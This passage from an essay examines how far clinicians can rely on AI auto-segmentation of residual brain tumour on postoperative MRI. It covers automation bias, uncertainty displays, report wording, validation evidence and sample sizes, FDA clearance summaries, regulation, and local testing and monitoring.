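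Some studies can't detect this problem because they have no independent reference. *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software*, a 2026 systematic review, lists an earlier test of the same program on 20 prostate patients that compared the two oncologists only with each other.

The time savings are more certain. In *Clinical validation of deep learning algorithms for radiotherapy targeting* (2022), eight experts took a median of 15.5 minutes to outline a lung tumour from scratch and 5.4 minutes to edit the software's outline, with no significant change in accuracy. Starting from a human expert's draft cut the time by only 24%, which wasn't statistically significant.

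A randomised trial in October 2026 also reported a gain in quality for inexperienced clinicians. In ASCO AI in Oncology's *AI Auto-Segmentation Narrows the Gap Between Trainee and Attending Contours* (2026), trainees and junior doctors drew outlines for 36 prostate patients, either by hand or by editing the software's version. The edited outlines matched the senior doctors' approved versions better and took about 6 minutes less. However, the senior doctors made the approved versions by adjusting the trainees' outlines. If a smooth software outline makes them adjust less, the match improves even if the outline is no more accurate. The trial also provides no evidence about remnants, because the prostate is a single organ in a known place.

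### Uncertainty maps and confidence scores

Dratsch suggests in a Radiological Society of North America press release that showing the probability of each output might reduce automation bias, but the mammogram experiment didn't test this. Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues tested a related idea, uncertainty maps for the prostate and rectum, in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation* (2025). Ten networks outlined each organ, and a colour scale from blue to red showed how much their probabilities differed at each voxel. Four experienced oncologists edited the outlines for 35 patients without the map and then, at least four weeks later, with it.

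Three of the four oncologists were 14 to 33% faster with the uncertainty map, and the fourth only estimated the times. The biggest change was in the areas of low uncertainty, where the oncologists edited 50% fewer voxels of the prostate outline with the map. Rogowski and colleagues had instead expected them to concentrate on the uncertain areas. In one patient, the Dice score between an oncologist's edited outline and the network's was 0.91 without the map and 0.98 with it.

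This is good if the confident areas are right, and they probably were, because the networks had learned from the same hospital's outlines and their own outlines needed little correction. But Rogowski and colleagues compared the edited outlines with the network's and with each other, so they can't show whether the oncologists became more accurate. The oncologists also always saw the map in the second round, after outlining each patient once, which might explain some of the time saved.

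The result is more worrying for missed remnants, because a nodule that all ten networks miss looks certain on the map, and the oncologists reduced their editing most in areas that looked certain. One oncologist also said that inexperienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured zone.

Other studies of uncertainty maps asked clinicians which display they preferred. Rogowski and colleagues cite one in which oncologists preferred a rainbow-coloured probability map to a single contour, and another in which oncologists and radiation therapists preferred a map with only two levels, certain and uncertain. Neither finding shows that clinicians make fewer errors with the display they prefer.

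*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) reports an experiment on breast cancer diagnosis with software that was about 80% accurate. When the software showed a low confidence score, participants trusted it less, agreed with it less often and took longer. A high score had no significant effect on trust or agreement, but diagnostic performance fell slightly. Low scores may therefore be useful for making clinicians more cautious, while high scores add little and could do some harm.

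Software that marks every small remnant as doubtful could lead radiologists to ignore it, even when it finds real tumour. A 2024 statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, describes *algorithmic aversion*, in which people reject a program's correct advice.

### Five ways to display a small remnant

Suppose the surgeon's software reports 0.4 mL of residual enhancing tumour, with a 90% interval of 0.1 to 1.3 mL based on its errors on past patients. The table shows what the surgeon would learn from each of five displays.

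| Display | What it shows here | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Colour map | Doubt along nearly the whole line | Doesn't separate an uncertain edge from uncertainty about whether the line is tumour |
| Volume with interval | 0.4 mL (0.1 to 1.3 mL) | Gives no location |
| Chance of crossing a cut-off | About 10% above 1 mL and 80% above 0.175 mL | Needs well-calibrated probabilities and a separate figure for each cut-off |
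| Flag for review | "Check this region" | Makes scans without a flag look safe |
| No number | "Too small to measure reliably" | Hides the upper limit and could look like a clean scan |

The figures in the third row are based on the assumptions that the software's errors are roughly proportional to volume and that the interval leaves out 5% of patients at each end.

Colour maps of uncertainty suit large regions better than small ones. *Fully automated segmentation of clinical target volume in cervical cancer* (2022) shows a typical map, with low uncertainty at the centre of the target and higher uncertainty near the boundary. A clinician can use this pattern to check the edge of a large region, but it is less useful for a 0.4 mL remnant, which is mostly edge, or a line one voxel thick, which is all edge.

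Withholding the number keeps the clinician from anchoring on it, and seems reasonable for remnants smaller than any the developers have tested the software on. Here, though, the upper limit of 1.3 mL is useful because it makes a remnant larger than 5 mL (RANO class 3B) very unlikely.

Navarro-Ballester (2026), in *Bridging the validation gap in artificial intelligence in radiology*, recommends calibrated probabilities, flags for low-confidence cases and warnings about scans that differ from the training data. These recommendations are a radiologist's opinion, and none of the reader studies above tested a volume interval or a crossing probability. I would still choose the interval for the written report, with a flag on the screen, because the interval lets the reader compare the measurement with any cut-off.

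### One report line, written three ways

With the interval, the line in the report could read:

> Residual enhancing tumour 0.4 mL (90% interval 0.1 to 1.3 mL). RANO class undetermined, because the interval includes the 1 mL cut-off.

The interval also includes 0.175 mL, so the software's estimate isn't precise enough to determine whether the resection was complete by that definition. A radiologist would then have to decide the class from the images or leave it undecided. A trial might accept the 10% risk that the remnant is above 1 mL and assign the patient to class 2, but it should make that choice in advance.

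Reporting "0.4 mL" without an interval would put the patient in class 2B, near total resection, and give readers no reason to check the value. The 0.4 mL figure would also become the baseline for the next measurement, so a later reading of 0.7 mL would look like 75% growth, even though both values lie well within the first measurement's interval.

"Confidence 92%" is worse, because the surgeon can't tell what the 92% refers to. It could be the average tumour probability of the voxels inside the outline. If those probabilities are well calibrated, about 0.37 mL of the 0.4 mL is tumour, but the figure doesn't cover tumour outside the outline. It could also be a predicted Dice score, the chance that there is any tumour in the scan, or the chance that the remnant is no larger than 1 mL, which is about 90% by the interval above. A surgeon might mistake that last figure for a 92% chance that the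 outline is right, and operate on the wrong spot.

Even the full line in the report, with its lower limit of 0.1 mL, doesn't guarantee that any tumour is present. If the experts who drew the reference outlines labelled every bright line as tumour, the interval describes the volume of bright tissue. A thin line like this one is more often a reaction to surgery, so the true tumour volume could well be zero. The report needs a second sentence from the radiologist, for example: "Thin and linear, not bright on plain T1; reaction to surgery more likely than tumour."

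### What each clinician needs to know

Radiologists need the most detail, because everyone else depends on their check. They should know which lesions the software tends to miss (such as single dots and faint patches), what it wrongly marks (such as blood, vessels and thickened dura), and the size below which it deletes what it has found. A radiologist who knows that the software removes every piece under 0.05 mL has a reason to search the cavity wall when the result is blank.

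In AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* (2026), Pesapane argues that readers should also learn where a model came from, how well calibrated it is, how it fails at their own hospital and how it affects their own perception. The effect on perception is the hardest of these to teach from a manual, but a hospital could do it by showing radiologists their own readings of scans that the software got wrong.

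Surgeons often decide from the report and a few images, so they need to know where the suspected tumour is, whether a radiologist compared it with the plain T1 scan, and how large it could plausibly be. The software's average Dice score is of little use to them. If the radiologist has rejected the outline, that should appear in the report before any volume.

Radiation oncologists need to know about tissue far from the main target, because the margin covers most errors near it. For glioblastoma, they need to know about any islands the software drew elsewhere in the brain, and for metastases, the size below which the software often misses them.

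Clinicians should also know who has already edited the outline. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* (2026) found that dosimetrists, who plan the radiation dose, were the first to review 43% of the software's organ outlines, and oncologists 38%. Oncologists had reviewed all the manual outlines. An oncologist who receives a corrected outline may assume the earlier reviewer searched for missed tumour, when that person may only have tidied the edges.

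Medical oncologists, who decide whether to continue a drug, mostly need to know how reliable a measured change is. The report should state whether the same software version and scanner produced both measurements, whether anyone edited the outlines, and whether the lesion is large enough to measure under RANO 2.0. It should also state whether the patient has started bevacizumab since the last scan, because the drug alone can shrink the enhancing volume.

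All four need a plain warning when the patient or scan falls outside the range on which the developers tested the software. For example, the scan may have 5 mm slices when the test scans had 1 mm slices, or the patient may be a child when all the test patients were adults. Product labels can list such limits, but a surgeon reading a report won't have the label at hand. The software shouldn't just print a wider interval in these cases, because nobody knows how much wider it should be. The report could instead read: "Slices thicker than in the validation scans. Automatic volume not reliable; radiologist's measurement follows."

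## What evidence would justify reliance

Telling a surgeon that a scan lies outside the validated range helps only if the validation was a good test. For remnants under 1 mL it often wasn't, because even large test sets can contain very few of them. So a hospital needs to know what kind of test the developer ran and how many small regions it included.

### Six kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can show about a small region | What it leaves open |
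|---|---|---|
| Internal test score | The network can learn the region from these scans | Whether it works on other scanners |
| External validation by size | How often the software finds remnants under 1 mL elsewhere | Whether its errors change a decision |
| Agreement on the decision | How often software and experts put a patient on the same side of a cut-off | Whether the experts were right |
| Reader study | What clinicians do with the output, including wrong output | Whether they behave the same in a busy clinic |
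| Prospective study | Whether care changes and patients gain | Whether the result holds for later versions |
| Monitoring | Whether performance lasts in this hospital | Misses that nobody notices |

The first five rows run roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest. Monitoring can't start until the hospital uses the tool, and monitoring is a poor substitute for the other kinds of evidence.

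An internal test uses patients from the same hospitals that supplied the training scans, so the software has already been trained on images from the same scanners and labels from the same annotators. Training data can also leak into the test. The *Risk-of-Bias Assessment Rubric*, a supplement to a systematic review, rates a study as high risk if its developers divided the data by slice instead of by patient, because neighbouring slices from one patient are nearly identical. The rubric also lists small enhancing regions as prone to overfitting and poor sensitivity. However, it rates a study as low risk overall if most domains are low risk and no critical domain, such as data separation or external validation, is high risk. A study that neglected small regions could apparently still be rated low risk.

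External validation removes the advantage of familiar scans, but its results have to include failure rates as well as averages. Slachta and colleagues cite a 2023 test across 12 hospitals in which DeepMedic, an older network, produced outliers in 8.75% of cases by Dice and 36.21% by Hausdorff distance. The rates for nnU-Net were 3.65% and 2.65%, so DeepMedic produced outliers about 2.4 times as often by Dice and about 14 times as often by Hausdorff distance.

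Agreement on the decision is better evidence still, provided that the developer tests the quantity clinicians use. InferCare RECIST, a product that measures tumours on CT, had an average diameter error of 3.2 to 5.3% over 102 cases, according to the clearance record reproduced in Innolitics' *InferCare RECIST*. That is useful to an oncologist who judges growth by diameter. For TumorSight Viz, which outlines breast tumours on MRI, Innolitics' *TumorSight Viz* gives an average surface Dice of 0.92, which sounds excellent, but also an average error of 1.32 cm in the tumour's longest dimension. A reader could not have inferred that error from the surface Dice.

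*Artificial intelligence based volumetric measurements* evaluated Neosoma's cleared glioma software using data from 214 people in public datasets and 49 patients at Mount Sinai in New York. The study compared response assessments under the RANO criteria with the diagnoses of the hospital's tumour board, the meeting of specialists that decides treatment. A board is a better reference than a single outline because it knows the patient's history. The study also found that different AI programs gave consistent enhancing volumes, but this is weaker evidence because programs trained on similar scans may share the same errors.

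Reader studies have to include scans on which the software is wrong, as the mammography experiments did. For residual glioblastoma, they would also need a later scan or a tissue sample to establish the right answer.

Prospective studies are the rarest kind of evidence. Slachta and colleagues classify all 13 open-source tools in their review as research-stage and name the lack of prospective validation as a main obstacle. They also report that 85% of studies on automated response assessment were at risk of bias in how they selected patients.

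A prospective trial would have to be fairly large. Suppose radiologists working alone put 12% of patients on the wrong side of the 1 mL cut-off, and the software halves that to 6%. A trial that randomly assigned patients to reports with or without the software would need about 355 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A cheaper first step is a silent trial, in which the software processes each new scan but nobody sees the result until the radiologist has signed the report. This shows how often the software would have changed the report, at no risk to the patient.

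### Counting small lesions

Suppose software finds every one of 60 small lesions. Its true miss rate could still be about 5%. If the software misses a fraction $p$ of such lesions, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent lesions is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still give a clean result one time in twenty is

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Small lesions tested, none missed | Miss rate still plausible |
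|---|---|
| 18 | 15% |
| 37 | 8% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

The Copenhagen test of HD-GLIO had 18 patients with less than 1 mL of enhancing tumour. Even if the software had found the tumour in all 18, its true miss rate could still have been about one in seven.

To show a miss rate below 5%, a developer needs to test 59 lesions if the software misses none, 93 if it misses one and 124 if it misses two.

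The total number of patients is a poor guide to how thoroughly a test covers small remnants. Of the 248 scans in Luque and colleagues' test at a second hospital, 31% had no tumour in the reference and 54% had more than 1 mL, which leaves about 37 with a small remnant. If the software had found all 37, the true miss rate for small remnants could still have been 8%. At the same proportions, a developer would need about 400 scans to include 60 small remnants.

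Scans of the same patient resemble each other, as do metastases in the same brain, so counting each one separately makes a test look larger than it is. Suppose 60 small metastases come from 12 patients with five each, and the correlation between lesions in the same patient is 0.5. The usual correction divides the count by $1+(5-1)\times0.5=3$, so the 60 lesions carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. With no misses, the miss rate could then plausibly be as high as 14%, rather than the 5% limit for 60 independent lesions.

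### What American clearance summaries disclose

Every product in the next table entered the American market through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer persuades the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The route doesn't require a trial showing that patients benefit. The FDA publishes a summary written by the manufacturer.

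The earlier product used for comparison can be quite different from the new one. The FDA cleared Neosoma's glioma software, NS-HGlio, in 2022 based on a comparison with NeuroQuant, a program that measures brain structures and lesions. In June 2026, it cleared Cercare Medical's Oncology Virtual Expert based on a comparison with NS-HGlio (FDA, 2026).

| Product and year | Limits on use | Test patients | Dice | Numerical pass marks disclosed |
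|---|---|---|---|---|
| NS-HGlio, 2022 | Adults with proven high-grade glioma | 33 | 0.80 after surgery, all regions together | None |
| DeepMets, 2025 | Metastases of 10 mm or more; no previous craniotomy | 158 | 0.70 | Five |
| GBrain MRI, 2025 | Not after tumour surgery | 131 | 0.73 for enhancement under 4.2 mL, 0.85 for larger | None |
| Neosoma Brain Mets, 2025 | Adults with known brain tumours | 70 | 0.86 | Five |
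| Oncology Virtual Expert, 2026 | Adults with proven glioma | 100 | 0.71 enhancing, 0.82 FLAIR | None |

Innolitics' *NS-HGlio*, which reproduces the summary, reports that the software scored 0.88 before surgery and 0.80 after it, compared with 0.84 and 0.74 for three neuroradiologists. The summary gives no result for enhancing tumour alone and none by size. The experts' 0.74 is far above the agreement of 0.48 to 0.58 that earlier studies found between experts outlining enhancing tissue after surgery, so the test probably included larger regions or later scans. The summary lists 132 MRIs from 33 patients, exactly four per patient. The software needs four sequences, so the test may have covered only 33 scanning sessions.

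Cercare's test gives a second, indirect source of evidence on NS-HGlio. The company ran both products on 425 scans of 100 patients treated for glioma in Missouri. Its own software averaged 0.706 for enhancing tissue, and the summary describes NS-HGlio's result only as comparable. The 0.80 from 2022 would therefore lead a buyer to expect too much for this region. The summary states both that performance was consistent across lesion sizes and that it rose with lesion volume, but it gives no figure for any size.

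Press coverage can omit the weaker score. AuntMinnie's *Cercare Medical gets FDA clearance for brain tumor segmentation AI* reports only one Dice score from the company, 0.82, which matches the score for the FLAIR region.

The GBrain summary, from FDA (2025), is the most informative about small regions, although the product is contraindicated after tumour surgery and so can't help the surgeon. Below 4.2 mL, the software's volumes explained 68% of the variation in the experts' volumes ($R^2$ of 0.68), compared with 90% for larger regions. The overall $R^2$ was at least 0.94, higher than in either group, because large tumours dominate it. The median Dice was also lower for the faintest enhancement (0.69) than for the brightest (0.87). But the summary puts all regions under 4.2 mL in one group, so it doesn't separate the results for a 0.2 mL speck from those for a 4 mL nodule.

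The two metastasis products disclose their pass marks, which differ a lot.

| Measure | DeepMets: required | DeepMets: achieved | Brain Mets: required | Brain Mets: achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metastases found | Over 80% | 90% | At least 85% | 90% |
| False lesions per scan | Under 0.5 | 0.35 | At most 5 | 0.57 |
| Dice | At least 0.65 | 0.70 | At least 0.70 | 0.86 |

Neosoma set a limit for false lesions ten times as high as the makers of DeepMets did. Its software stayed far below that limit but would have failed the DeepMets one. The FDA's *510(k) Summary* (2025) for DeepMets explains that its makers took some pass marks from similar cleared products and estimated the rest from the literature and clinical judgement. It also reports that the software did worse in some subgroups, marking 0.57 false lesions per scan in patients over 71, 0.54 on Philips scanners and 0.51 on 3-tesla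 scanners. At a hospital with only Philips scanners, the software would therefore miss its own pass mark. In patients with more than 15 metastases, it marked 0.75 false lesions per scan and found 80% of the lesions.

The FDA's *510(k) Summary* for Neosoma Brain Mets reports consistent results across site, scanner, age, sex and several other groupings, but lesion size is not one of them. DeepMets excludes the smallest lesions from its intended use, which at least makes that limit clear to buyers.

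Blank images distort average scores here, as they do in competitions. An Innolitics record for another cleared product gives an average Dice of 0.95 over all contrast images but 0.83 over those where the software correctly found tumour. If the software rightly drew nothing on all the other images, and so scored 1 on each, they made up about 70% of the total. To pass, significantly more than half of the product's scores had to exceed 0.88. With that many blank images scoring 1, it would probably have passed however badly it outlined tumour.

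Some records disclose even less. For OnQ Neuro, cleared in 2021, Innolitics' *OnQ Neuro* reports only that the brain tumour results met the acceptance criteria.

### Current rules in America, Europe and Britain

Software can change after a hospital has tested it. The FDA's final guidance on such changes, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), is not legally binding. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, a plan describes which changes a manufacturer will make to an AI product and how it will assess them. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A hospital that buys such a product should therefore ask for notice of every update, because a new version with a better average score may do worse on small remnants.

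The FDA's broader guidance on AI devices, covering them from design to use, came out as a draft in January 2025. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list, the topics it will finish as resources allow. In *AI as health care*, the law firm Hogan Lovells interprets the guidance to mean that developers are expected to validate their products in representative populations and monitor them for drift once they are on sale. Manufacturers must already report adverse events, but they can't report a missed 0.4 mL remnant that nobody notices.

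In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 puts software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, and in class IIb if a wrong decision could lead to surgery. An independent body must assess software in both classes. Manufacturers with certificates under the older rules have until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, depending on the device's risk. The regulation requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and the highest-risk class, so a European hospital may have to ask the manufacturer for figures that an American one can look up.

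The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds requirements on training data, record-keeping and human oversight for AI in devices that need an independent assessment. As adopted, the Act applies these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone this to August 2028 at the latest, so a buyer should ask which date the manufacturer is working to.

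In Britain, NICE and the Royal College of Radiologists both recommend that a trained professional review automated contours. Their guidance does not rely on a minimum score or set a required accuracy for enhancing tumour under 1 mL, so the hospital has to set one itself.

### Checks before a hospital starts

A local test can be modest if the hospital designs it around the remnants it cares about.

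1. *Read the intended use.* GBrain excludes patients after tumour surgery, and DeepMets excludes anyone with a previous craniotomy (an operation that opens the skull). Either product would be the wrong choice for the surgeon's patient, whatever its scores.
2. *Collect consecutive scans.* Take every early postoperative scan over a fixed period, including the poor ones and those with no remnant, on the hospital's own scanners.
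3. *Have a neuroradiologist record the answer first.* This prevents anchoring on the software's outline.
4. *Count errors by size.* Record how many remnants under 1 mL the software missed, how many clean scans it marked, and how many patients it put on the wrong side of the cut-off.
5. *Write down the pass marks in advance.* Otherwise a disappointing result tends to become acceptable.

The hospital should also test what happens when a scan is incomplete. In the bevacizumab study, Le and colleagues at UCLA used NS-HGlio only for patients with all four sequences. For the others, a trained lab member, supervised by a neuroradiologist, outlined an approximate region by hand and used a brightness threshold to pick out the enhancing part. A clinic without such a fallback might mix measurements from two methods in the same patient without reporting it.

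A small local test can identify a bad tool, but it includes too few patients to prove that a tool is good. If the software misclassifies 5 of 60 patients, the observed error rate is 8%, but the true rate could plausibly be 17%. The test is mainly useful for checking whether the published results hold locally.

### When to stop

A hospital should suspend automatic volumes until someone repeats the test whenever it changes its scanner or protocol, begins scanning a new patient group, or updates the software, even if the manufacturer's plan covers the update. Cercare's label limits volume comparisons to scans from the same scanner model with consistent settings, so a patient whose baseline comes from the old scanner needs a manual comparison. A new patient group could come from a neurosurgical unit that starts to treat children or sends patients who have had a new drug.

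A rising edit rate is harder to spot by eye, but simple arithmetic helps. If radiologists substantially edited 20% of outlines during the local test, they should edit about 10 in the next 50 scans. If nothing has changed, they would edit 16 or more only about 3% of the time, so 16 is a sensible trigger for investigating. A low count is also a concern. Four or fewer edits would happen by chance about 2% of the time, and may mean that the software has improved or that the reviewers have stopped checking.

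Edit rates can't reveal missed remnants, because a reviewer who trusts a blank result has nothing to edit. A second neuroradiologist could look for them by reading 20 scans with blank results each quarter, without seeing the first report. If none of the first 20 contains a missed remnant, up to 14% of scans with blank results could still contain one. After three quarters with no missed remnants, that figure falls to 5%. Follow-up scans provide a slower check, since a nodule that grows where the software drew nothing may have been there from the start.

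### An assurance argument for residual tumour at 1 mL

An assurance argument consists of a claim about a tool, the support for that claim, and the limits of the claim. Here is a short one for RANO's 1 mL cut-off, based on results from Luque and colleagues.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In adults with glioblastoma, on early postoperative MRI, the software's volume can sort patients in a registry into those with more than 1 mL of enhancing tumour and those with less, after a neuroradiologist has reviewed the outline. |
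| Evidence | At a hospital outside the training data, the uncorrected software agreed with the reference class in about 218 of 248 patients (88%, plausible range 84 to 92%). Few patients lie close to the cut-off. |
| Remaining gap | The software missed about 17 of 134 patients with more than 1 mL. Nobody has tested how well reviewers catch such misses, or whether the reference outlines were right. |
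| Limit of use | Not for a second operation, not for the 0.175 mL cut-off, and not after a scanner change or update until the hospital repeats its test. For software volumes from 0.3 to 2 mL, the neuroradiologist measures the remnant independently. |

The band from 0.3 to 2 mL is a starting guess, and the local test should replace it. It extends well below 1 mL because this software found only about 60% of the tumour volume on average, so a reading of 0.7 mL could easily come from a remnant of more than 1 mL. The surgeon's 0.4 mL falls inside the band, so the neuroradiologist would measure it by hand.

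The claim covers a registry because its analysts can tolerate some errors if they know the error rate. The present evidence would contradict a promise that a trial would miss fewer than 5% of large remnants, since the observed rate is 13%. Reviewers might lower that rate, but only a reader study could show by how much.

The expert reference is the weakest step, because software that makes the same mistakes as the experts about reactive lines would still match it. The most useful evidence to add would be follow-up scans from the patients near the cut-off.

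### Whether these demands delay useful tools

Some clinicians would object that radiologists, who usually estimate the remnant by eye, don't have to provide this evidence. Surgeons misjudge how much they have removed, and experts who outline the same remnant agree poorly. Software that classifies 88% of patients correctly may already be an improvement, and if so, every year of extra testing leaves patients with the worse method. Hospitals also test very few other measurements this carefully.

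The objection is right that the fair comparison is with radiologists working as they do now, so a local test should score a second radiologist against the same reference. If the second radiologist puts 12% of patients in the wrong class, a hospital has no good reason to reject software for the same error rate. It would also be unreasonable to require a randomised trial before a radiologist may use the software for a first draft.

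But radiologists keep reading the scans after a hospital installs the software, and the mammography experiments suggest that they find fewer lesions when the software has marked nothing. A tool that is as good as a radiologist could therefore make the combined reading worse than a radiologist's alone. The software also repeats its errors. A program that deletes every piece under 0.05 mL does so for every patient in every hospital that uses it, whereas two radiologists often make different mistakes.

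Collecting enough small remnants takes far longer than regulatory review. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database shows that the agency received NS-HGlio's application on 15 June 2022 and cleared it on 27 September, and that it cleared GBrain's 2025 application in 24 days. A hospital that does postoperative scans on 100 glioblastoma patients each year would need about four years to see 60 remnants under 1 mL. Four such hospitals could do it in one year if they agreed on one protocol and ran the software silently while their radiologists reported as usual.
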